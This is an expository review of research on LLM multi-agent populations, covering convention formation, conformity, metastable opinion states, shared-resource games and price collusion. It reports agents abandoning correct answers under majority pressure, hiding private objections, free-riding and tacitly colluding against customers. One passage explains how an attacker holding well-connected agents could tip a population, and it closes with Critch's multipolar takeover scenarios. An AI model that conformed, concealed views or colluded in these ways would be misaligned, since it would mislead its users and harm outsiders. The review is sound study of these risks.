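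Small changes to the instructions could also determine whether a convention formed. When Bin Tareaf presented the agent's role as a table instead of a sentence, the share of runs in which Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, formed a convention fell from 90 per cent to zero. Agents using a small version of Llama 3.1 never formed a convention under the standard instructions but always did when given a self-interested role.

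Leaked knowledge is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use these groups as stand-ins for human societies. It matters less for predicting how AI agents will behave, because a deployed agent also retains what it learned in training. The sensitivity to wording is a problem for both purposes.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

The first experiments compared single agents with groups of a few dozen. The final version of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, published in August 2026 by Flint (the same researcher as Flint Ashery), Aiello and colleagues, examines the group sizes in between and much larger ones. The team tested four models (Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1) on eleven pairs of words such as "man" and "woman".

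Running a language model for every choice in a very large group would cost too much. But with two words, an agent has only a limited number of possible memories. Each meeting has four possible combinations of its own word and its partner's, so a memory of up to five meetings can take

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

forms. For each form, Flint and colleagues gave the memory to the model once and read off the scores, w, that it assigned to the two words as the next word of its answer. They converted the scores into probabilities with the standard formula

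P(word 1) = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)),

where T sets how random the choices are. In the simulation, an agent looks up its current memory in the stored table and draws a word with the stored probability. Quadir, who wrote the announcement for City St George's, University of London, puts the largest simulated groups at a million agents.

The shortcut appears sound. In one case, Flint and colleagues compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, and chance would produce about three. In the three cases the team checked, groups of live agents also settled on each word about as often as the simulated groups did.

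In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways, which appeared with both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o:

- It amplified a preference. Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than this leaning would suggest.
- It created one. Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- It reversed one. Single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

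Simple mathematical versions of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed leaning, produce only the first effect. The other two require agents whose leanings change with what they remember, as in the table for Q and M. The direction of a group's bias also depends on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his".

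These words come from a benchmark for stereotypes, so it is easy to read too much into the results. Flint and colleagues describe the bias as internal to the game and note that it does not correspond directly to misalignment with human values. They make no claim about which word a group ought to choose. The choice affects only points, and both words earn the same number, so a group that settles on "gay" harms no one. The experiments do not show whether a group would drift in the same way towards a false word or a choice that injured someone. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, groups of neutral agents still developed a bias that grew with group size, but the researchers did not test this version as widely.

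For every model and every pair of words, the larger the group, the more likely it was to settle on its favourite. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of agreeing groups that chose "African" rose as follows:

| Number of agents | Groups choosing "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This size was 2 for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". The kind of bias could also change with group size. Llama 3.1's preference for "straight" turned into a group preference for "gay" only in groups of six or more, so tests of smaller groups would not have revealed the reversal.

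Group size matters because chance has less effect on the overall split in larger groups. Suppose each agent independently chooses M with a probability of 51 per cent. In a group of 24, the share that chooses M typically differs from 51 per cent by about 10 percentage points, so Q leads almost as often as M. In a group of 10,000, the typical difference is half a point, and M leads about 98 per cent of the time. A small group can therefore agree on whichever word happens to be ahead before a slight systematic bias has time to take effect, which is less likely in a large group.

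Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, analysed a related game without points, in which one agent speaks and the other only listens. GPT-4o agents had to choose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat". In groups of 8 the winner varied from run to run, and in groups of 800 it was consistently "Cat". Tanaka's mathematical model shows where the luck comes from. An agent may be evenly torn between two labels, but it can utter only one, and the listener treats that one word as evidence. Let U be the sum of the squared average probabilities of the labels, which is lowest when all labels are equally popular and reaches 1 when everyone agrees. From a perfectly even start, a single exchange raises U on average by

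(α²/N²)(1 − 1/K),

where N is the number of agents, K is the number of labels and α is how far a listener moves towards what it hears. In a group ten times as large, each exchange gives a push only a hundredth as strong. If agents could transmit their exact probabilities instead of one word, an even start would stay even.

Group size may also matter when agents follow the majority of the whole group. De Marzo and colleagues studied groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that as groups grew, the majority's influence stayed level or rose, while the agents' own leanings tended to weaken.

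### What the mean-field analysis adds

Simulations show which word wins, but they don't show whether the losing word could have survived. For this, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, an approximation in which each agent responds to the population average instead of to particular others. It describes a group so large that luck no longer matters. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k. This share changes according to

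dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

The first term covers agents whose memory k was replaced when they played again. The second covers agents whose new memory is k. Agents with memories i and j meet in proportion to xᵢxⱼ, and P_k(i, j), which comes from the stored table, is the probability that the first agent leaves the meeting with memory k.

Everyone agreeing on one word is a resting point of this equation if agents whose memories contain only that word always repeat it. Flint and colleagues then tested whether the agreement is stable, meaning that deviations by a few agents die out rather than grow. They linearised the equation around the point of agreement and calculated the largest eigenvalue, which gives the growth rate of the most persistent deviation. The agreement is stable if this eigenvalue is negative and unstable if it is positive.

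For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs. Large groups of these models always choose the same word only because they always begin with empty memories, which leads them to one of the two stable states. A group that had already agreed on the other word could keep it. For Llama 3.1, agreement on one of the words was unstable in most pairs, so a large group that began with everyone saying "straight", for example, would drift away from it. An operator who dislikes a GPT-4o group's convention might therefore only need to start the group differently, but with Llama 3.1 the operator would have to change how the agents respond.

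The analysis also explains why large Llama 3.1 groups never agreed on "less" or "more". Agreement on either word is unstable, so the groups keep using both.

These results complicate the idea that a convention is one of several stable ways of acting. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that whether a shared word counts as a norm can depend on the size of the population, the model and the available options. If a large group always ends up with the same word, that word looks less like a convention that could have been different, even where a second stable state exists mathematically.

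### Mixed groups and networks

All the groups so far consisted of copies of one model, and any two agents could meet. Later experiments relaxed each of these conditions.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed eight agents from each of three models, which belonged to the same family but differed in strength. Each agent's memory was initially filled with its model's own label, a meaningless string of letters. In all seven families tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. When the researchers instead mixed three models of similar size from different families, no model clearly dominated, and the group adopted their labels 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time.

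Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a model amplifies the majority in its own memory. An agent that has mostly heard one label may use it about as often as it has heard it, or nearly every time. Larger models amplify the majority more, so their agents use the same label consistently while the smaller models' agents waver. If this also holds outside the game, an operator who adds a few small models to a large one for variety may get less variety than expected.

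Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored probabilities of the four models to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks where each agent could meet only its neighbours. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs whatever the shape of the network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With one of its pairs, "tall" and "short", at least 99.5 per cent of groups chose "tall" when any agent could meet any other, but at least 94.5 per cent chose "short" when each agent had only four neighbours.

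Networks had a much larger effect on committed minorities. In groups of 10,000 where anyone could meet anyone, overturning the favoured word took more committed agents than overturning the other word in 34 of 44 cases, which supports the earlier finding from small groups. On a network with a few highly connected agents, Passaro and colleagues found that the median share of committed agents needed was 35 per cent if they occupied the least connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 3 per cent if they occupied the best-connected positions. An attacker who controlled the best-connected agents would only need to make them repeat one word to their many neighbours, without tampering with any other agent.

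## When conformity holds a population in a state its members do not favour

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching a partner, but De Marzo and colleagues found that language-model agents tended to conform even without points. When asked to choose between two opposed opinions, the agents tended to support whichever one most of the others held. This conformity can keep a population on one side of a question even though each member would more often choose the other side if the group were evenly divided. Such a state is called metastable because it lasts a long time even though another state fits the agents' own leanings better.

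### Opinions without rewards

Each population consisted of 50 copies of one model, and each copy started with one of two opinions. At every step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents and their opinions, and prompted it to choose one of the two opinions to support. The answer replaced the agent's old opinion. Agents had no memory, and the list did not include their own previous answer.

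De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", but six were trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs". One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, that started evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When 70 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with one opinion and some with the other. When 90 per cent did, nearly every run stayed with biological sex classification.

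This did not happen with every topic or model. Gemma groups always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when almost all the agents had initially favoured fossil fuels. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, always moved to supporting gender self-identification.

### How a second stable state arises

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at each possible division of the group. One formula fitted almost every model and pair:

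P(m) = ½[tanh β(m + h) + 1]

Here P is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The balance of opinion, m, is the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. The pull of the majority, β, sets how sharply the agent responds to the balance, and at β = 0 the agent chooses at random. The agent's own leaning, h, shifts the balance it responds to. With h = 0.2, an agent treats an even split as an unbiased agent would treat a majority of 60 to 40 for the first opinion.

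The same formula describes a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside magnetic field. Physicists had already worked out when such a system has two stable states.

If an answer for the first opinion counts as 1 and an answer for the second as −1, the average answer is 2P(m) − 1, or tanh β(m + h). The population stays where it is only if new answers reproduce the existing balance:

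m = tanh β(m + h)

A solution of this equation is stable if the slope of the curve there, β(1 − m²), is below 1. When chance shifts the balance slightly, the average answer shifts by that amount times the slope. A slope below 1 therefore shrinks the disturbance until the population returns to the solution, while a slope above 1 makes it grow.

A population can have two stable states only if β is greater than 1, because otherwise the curve is never steep enough to cross the line of equal balance more than once. Even then, a stronger leaning makes the disfavoured state less stable, until it disappears when the slope there reaches exactly 1. At that point m² = 1 − 1/β. Substituting this into the equation for the balance gives the strongest leaning that a trapped population can withstand:

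h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A pair of opinions is in the metastable region if β is above 1 and the leaning, in either direction, is smaller than h_c.

For β = 2, the critical leaning is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. With a leaning of 0.2, an agent facing an even split picks the favoured side 69 per cent of the time, and a population that starts evenly split ends up with about 99 per cent on that side. But a population with about 94 per cent on the other side stays there, because an agent that sees a list with that split picks the favoured opinion only about 6 per cent of the time. If more than about 71 per cent of agents start on the disfavoured side, the population settles with most agents on that side, and if fewer do, it settles with most on the favoured side.

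With a leaning of 0.3, an agent facing an even split picks the favoured side 77 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than before, but the population no longer gets stuck on the disfavoured side. If everyone starts on that side and all agents answer at once in each round, its expected share falls to 94 per cent, then 91, then 89, and after twelve rounds it has lost its majority. A test of single agents might barely detect the difference between the two leanings, even though that difference determines whether the population can recover.

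Chance could eventually free a trapped population of finite size, but this may take an extremely long time. With 50 agents and a leaning of 0.2, about 47 hold the disfavoured opinion, and this number typically fluctuates by two or three. It would have to fall by about 11, to 36, for the group to escape. In a group of 500, it would have to fall by about 110, while the typical fluctuation is only seven or eight.

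More than 60 per cent of opinion pairs were in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Google's Gemini and about 30 per cent for ChatGPT (tested as GPT-5 mini). The researchers checked the region's calculated boundary by running 20 random pairs per model, starting with 95 per cent of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. Groups inside the region generally stayed with that opinion, and groups outside it returned to the one they favoured.

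### A group memory without individual memory

When a population has two stable states, its present opinion depends on its past. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding committed agents and later removing them. On the gender pair, 35 committed agents moved the 50 ordinary ones to the opinion they did not favour, and they stayed there after the removal. On a pair about renewable energy, the ordinary agents returned to their original opinion even after contact with 225 committed ones.

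The researchers also changed the number of committed agents gradually, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The population switched opinion at a different point in each direction. Between these points, two populations with identical members and the same number of committed agents could hold opposite opinions, depending on which side had been stronger earlier. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnet is taken away.

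The agents in the experiment kept no memory between answers, so each answer in effect came from a new copy of the model. The population's state persisted in the list of current opinions, which each agent read and then updated with its answer. Restarting the agents one at a time would therefore not free a trapped population, because each new copy would see the same majority. Restarting all of them from an even split would work, at least for a population with a clear leaning.

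### Why some populations recover

By contrast, the populations in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) returned, on average, towards their earlier behaviour once outside pressure ended. The two findings are compatible because the same mathematics allows both. The response curve that Magistrali and Shani fitted to their agents had a maximum slope of 0.90, which allows only one stable state. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.78 to 1.02.

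One likely reason for the shallow slope is that all of these populations ran on Llama 3.1 8B. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, that model had a comparatively weak pull towards the majority, and it escaped the trap on the gender pair there too.

Short memory may also have contributed to the recovery, but it can't explain it alone. Each agent saw only its five most recent meetings, not a full list of opinions, and a small sample often misrepresents the population. Even if an agent always copied the majority of five randomly chosen others, the slope of its average response to the population would never exceed 1.875, far below the maximum for an agent that copied the majority of a full list. But a slope of 1.875 is still enough for two stable states, and GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations had two in the naming game with the same length of memory.

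The task also differed. Magistrali and Shani's agents judged whether a computer-security alert needed further investigation, and they read a description of the incident before every choice. Unlike two bare slogans, such a description can help agents return to their own judgement, but this effect was probably weak in the main tests, which used a deliberately borderline alert. The agents also earned points for matching each other, which should have made recovery harder.

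Finally, these agents answered with more randomness, at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.2. Magistrali and Shani calculated that the upper limit on the slope would rise to 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.2, so a single stable state would no longer be guaranteed. They did not run populations at those settings. De Marzo and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 for two other models and found little effect. Running a strongly conformist model on the security task would test more directly which difference matters.

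### Whether the trapped populations were misaligned

De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state collective misalignment and conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee a safe group. "Misalignment" is too strong a term for what their experiment shows, because they judge a group only against where it would have settled from an even split. By that standard, a group that favours cats but settles on dogs is misaligned, even though neither choice is correct. Many of the political pairs have no correct answer either.

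The metastable region also includes pairs on which the agents have almost no preference. With β = 2 and h = 0.02, an agent facing an even split chooses the favoured side 52 per cent of the time. A population on the other side still counts as misaligned, even though its members barely prefer the favoured side. The shares of 60 and 30 per cent therefore measure how often a population can stay on either side, not how often it abandons a position that its members hold firmly.

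Also, h may not describe what an agent would choose alone, because the researchers estimated it from answers agents gave after seeing a list of others' opinions. An agent that sees no list might lean differently, as in the naming game, where the first few meetings could change a preference.

The agents also had little information besides the others' opinions, which came without reasons. In models that offered step-by-step reasoning, the researchers switched it off or set it to the minimum. An agent could reasonably have taken such a prompt as an invitation to join the others. Five wordings of the prompt produced the same S-shaped curve, though the wording sometimes moved a pair into or out of the metastable region. All five gave only a list of opinions and a request to choose.

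The experiment shows that a list of opinions without supporting arguments can override an agent's moderate leaning, and that the result can sustain itself. Whether conformity would also lead agents to abandon a fact or a firm principle depends on how they respond when they can check an answer or hear an argument.

### Reasoning and evidence

Conformity can also override what a model knows. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, first asked 23 open-weight models questions alone, then told them that four other models agreed on an answer, which was wrong. Among questions they had first answered correctly, the models switched to the wrong answer on 23 per cent of those testing broad knowledge, 55 per cent of the hard science questions and 71 per cent of the short factual ones. Some of the correct answers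 they abandoned had been lucky guesses.

Conformity was highest where a model had no way to check the answer. Across 57 subjects, the better the models did alone, the less they conformed (r = −0.92). De Marzo and colleagues' agents probably faced conditions that favour conformity, because an opinion with no correct answer can't be checked at all.

Reasoning first helped in mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can work out many of the answers. The model kept 78 per cent of its correct answers under pressure, up from 71 per cent without reasoning. When the others were right, it corrected 73 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 63 per cent. In subjects that depend on recall, reasoning changed neither figure reliably.

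The strongest published instruction to be firm that Hussain and Nielbo tested raised agents' resistance to wrong majorities by 8 percentage points on the broad-knowledge questions, but lowered their acceptance of right ones by 15 points. This resembles lowering β in the formula, which weakens the trap but also makes agents less likely to learn from a majority that is right.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning in 12 open-weight models facing seven others that all gave the same wrong answer. Conformity fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent when the models reasoned step by step. Without reasoning, conformity was 17.4 per cent when the prompt identified the others as AI assistants like the model itself, and 11.8 per cent when it identified them as humans. De Marzo and colleagues' standard prompt attributed the opinions to other AI agents,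 which may have increased conformity.

Studies disagree on whether stronger models conform more. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more, and they expect the problem to worsen as models become more capable. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and size, and the more accurate models they tested conformed less. The difference may come from the tasks, since a better model can read a list of opinions more faithfully but can also check more answers for itself.

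When agents exchange reasons, a correct opinion can gain an advantage. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents, using four fairly small models. In each of eight rounds, agents told their neighbours their position and one reason for it. On mathematics questions, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong. In a model fitted to the results, agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a majority of a given size has the same influence whether it is correct or wrong. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved groups towards the political right.

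In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) compared how groups of agents built on newer models responded to debatable and settled claims. Agents rated their agreement from 0 to 100. On debatable topics such as remote work, the group's average ended close to where it started for all four models. On the claims that vaccines are harmful and that the Earth is flat, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 groups moved back towards the model's own view by 27 to 46 points on average. DeepSeek groups did so clearly only for the flat Earth, and Gemini groups stayed near their starting point on both claims. Yang calls the return to the model's own view an artefact because it does not come from interaction, but it is the better outcome for anyone who wants a group to recover from a false belief.

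Agents can also go along with a group while continuing to represent a different view. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) placed 20 agents in discussions about social norms and assigned 16 of them a private objection. Across eight models, 64 to 94 per cent of the objectors did not voice opposition in public. Their instructions told them to fit in and said they were in the minority, but with both statements removed, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent. After one scripted participant openly objected, opposition rose sharply in 48 per cent of discussions for GPT-4o and in at most 26 per cent for each of the other seven models. The study counted neutral remarks as conformity and assigned the objections, so its figures do not measure how often agents hide views of their own. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise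 internally.

### When agents see only a few others

De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw the whole population, so a minority of dissenters was outnumbered in every agent's view. On a sparse network, where each agent sees only a few others, a cluster of dissenters can support each other. Agents at the edge of the cluster may see an even split, and their own leaning then makes them more likely to choose the opinion they favour. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, such an agent would choose it 69 per cent of the time, so the cluster could spread through a population that would otherwise stay with the opinion its members do not favour.

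This calculation assumes that agents respond to four neighbours as they would to 49, but they may not. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents running on a small Mistral model whether to share a political post. If 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, the agent did so at most 1 per cent of the time. If 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed, especially on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. When they measured the response separately for each number of contacts, mean-field theory predicted the spread well. The agents could not take back a post, so the experiment did not test recovery.

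De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found very little conformity on a grid where each agent saw four neighbours and answered "yes" or "no". For all three small models tested, the agent's own preference outweighed its neighbours' influence. The values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature imply that an agent would still choose its preferred answer about 94 per cent of the time if all four neighbours disagreed. A population like this could not stay in a state its members did not favour, but its members would agree almost as much without interacting. The question had no content beyond the two words, so the preference may have been little more than a tendency to answer "yes".

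Sparse connections also preserved disagreement in some of Yang's discussions among six agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude groups ended with a spread of 3 to 5 points when every agent heard all the others, but about 35 points when each agent heard only two others. Agents in DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed far apart on both networks. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) likewise found that groups remained more divided when agents mostly interacted with their own kind, but the effect also depended on the model.

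However, sparse networks are an unreliable safeguard. In the naming game, Passaro and colleagues found that populations of most models were easier to tip on networks than when any two agents could meet. Dhayalkar (2026) argues in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* that the network explains almost none of the outcome. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models revised their confidence in a claim after hearing from another agent, then used the results to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. In four of the eight models, small increases in confidence accumulated until the population was confident of false claims, whatever the network.

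The error in these populations came from how agents respond to each other, not from being trapped by an early majority. If each exchange raises average confidence by b, T exchanges raise it by Tb, up to the maximum, and the starting point affects only how long this takes. Making it easier for agents to escape a majority would therefore not help here.

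## Agents that serve different users and share a common resource

The agents in the naming game and the opinion experiments had no conflicting interests, so the worst their groups could do was agree on something their members did not favour. Agents that work for different people often have conflicting interests. When they draw on the same resource, such as a fishery, a computing cluster or a public database, they can each serve their own principal faithfully and together leave every principal worse off.

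### The arithmetic of a public good

Suppose each agent holds one unit of money for its principal and can either keep it or put it into a common pool. The pool doubles, and all the principals share it equally, including those whose agents put in nothing. Economists call this a public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, use the standard formula for the payoff to player i:

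πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α/N) Σⱼ cⱼ

Each of the N players starts with e, and player i contributes cᵢ to a pool that is then multiplied by α. With e = 1 and α = 2, a player who contributes 1 gets back 2/N from that contribution.

| | 4 players | 64 players |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the giver of one unit | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Payoff to each if all contribute | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff to each if none contribute | 1 | 1 |
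| Payoff to a single free-rider when all others contribute | 2.50 | 2.97 |

This is a social dilemma because an agent that cares only about its own principal keeps the unit whatever the others do, and its incentive to do so increases with the number of agents in the group.

An agent might contribute if it also gave some weight to the other principals. Suppose it values one unit for another principal as much as w units for its own. Contributing is then worthwhile if w exceeds (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)). This threshold is 0.33 with 4 players and 0.49 with 64, and it never reaches one half, so an agent that cares half as much about each other principal as about its own would find contributing worthwhile in a group of any size.

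*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it achieves its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society, including the harm it causes outsiders. An agent with w = 0 can be perfectly aligned with its operator and still fail to be socially aligned.

No principal gains by being the only one with a socially aligned agent. When three of four agents contribute, their principals get 1.5 each and the free-rider's principal gets 2.5, so principals who compare results have a reason to switch to the free-riding agent. Willis and colleagues have studied this kind of selection among strategies. Korinek and Balwit therefore want authorities to enforce existing norms on developers and operators, and they want new norms that apply directly to AI systems.

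### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. Then all the catches become public and the agents talk. Next, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, they can fish for the full 12 months and end up with 120 tons each. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each.

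Overfishing is less tempting than free-riding in the public goods game, because an agent that takes too much also has less to catch later. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The stock recovers only to 80 tons, so the group must catch 20 tons less the next month to refill the lake. If all five agents share this cut equally, the greedy agent gains 10 tons and then loses 4, while the others lose 4 each. The group loses 10 tons overall.

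Piatti and colleagues also wrote two scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a shared pasture and one about factories that pollute a river. They tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent, while most of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month.

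Much of this failure came from poor foresight. Adding one sentence, which warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, lengthened survival by four months on average. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch by itself, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. These solo scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models.

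GovSim is therefore a poor example of agents that behave well alone and badly together. The solo test closely predicted the group's result, and interaction helped, since overuse of the resource rose by 22 per cent when the agents could not talk.

Adding a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents lowered the survival rate from 53 to 33 per cent. The four had fished for three months before the newcomer joined, and its instructions were to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the others objected.

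Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as before. They also mixed models. GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in the first month when it fished with its own copies, caught less after stronger models proposed a limit. Whether this came in time depended on the mix:

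| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | all | 12 months |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | one in three | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1 month |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | none | 3.7 months |

Groups of GPT-4-turbo alone had survived every run, so one weaker member was enough to ruin a group that would otherwise have passed.

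How the task was framed mattered as much as which agents were in the group. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where the agents must remove rubbish, and kept the mathematics the same. Eight of eleven models passed every run in the house, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. Some agents in the house discussed taking turns, which none did in the fishery. How a model treats one shared resource is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat another.

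### Reasoning models that free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked whether agents would spend tokens to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if none contributed. Both totals include the 20 tokens available for sanctions.

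| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of free-riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The last four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the conventional models. The o1-mini agents gave less and less over time, while o3-mini at medium effort stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened.

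The free-riders may not have done anything wrong. The prompts gave the agents no goal and no principal. If someone had told o1-mini to earn as many tokens as possible, contributing nothing would have been faithful to that instruction wherever there were no sanctions. The cooperative agents may have been generous or may have misunderstood the game. One Llama agent explained that a full contribution would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets fewer than 5 back, although rewards from other members could make up some of the difference. Cooperation based on this mistake may disappear when a better model calculates the payoff correctly.

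Sanctions could in principle have made contributing in an agent's own interest too. With all seven agents in one group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them, but a single punishment token from each of the other six would reduce its payoff by 18. However, o1-mini agents chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time, and agents in the other group could not be punished.

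The high-effort o3-mini agents did use sanctions, and ended up with less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so their contributions alone should have brought them about 47.5 tokens a round, but they received 37. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, so punishment must have destroyed more than the group's contributions added. The result comes from one run of a model that is now old, but the arithmetic applies to any group with the same sanctions.

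### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

In a market, cooperation between agents can harm customers. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs 4 to supply. In each round, a hundred customers will pay up to 10 and buy from the cheaper shop, or divide evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge 10, each earns 300 per round. If one cuts its price to 9, it earns 500 that round and its rival earns nothing. If the rival retaliates and both prices fall to 5, each earns 50 in the next round. After two rounds, the shop that cut its price first has 550 instead of 600, and it falls further behind in every later round that prices stay at 5. An agent that foresees this will leave its price at 10, even if it never communicates with its rival and nobody has told it to collude.

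Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model pricing agents in simulated markets with a few sellers quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. They traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about price wars. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions also substantially affected how high prices rose. The latest version, from August 2026, extends the results to auctions.

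Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without using language. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) places its work in a line of research on simpler learners, including a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues showed this for algorithms trained by reinforcement learning. Language models add speed and sensitivity to wording. A shop owner might write an innocent instruction about protecting profits and get a result that would be illegal if two managers had agreed on it.

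These agents do their job well by the standard of direct alignment, but they do it at their customers' expense. Training all agents to be more cooperative would help the fishery but could make this market worse.

### Whether aligned agents would prevent the harm

Some researchers expect competition to defeat good agents on a much larger scale. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue regardless of which agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and people at the front and back can swap places without changing the destination.

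Critch's main example is a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. They eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep pace with the companies instead of being bypassed. All three versions end the same way because whoever remains still faces pressure to produce more. Critch concludes that making each system care about human survival is valuable but may not be enough, and that people must also reduce the competitive pressure.

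These are thought experiments, and Critch chose the ending of all three versions, so the fact that they end the same way doesn't show that the ending is hard to avoid.

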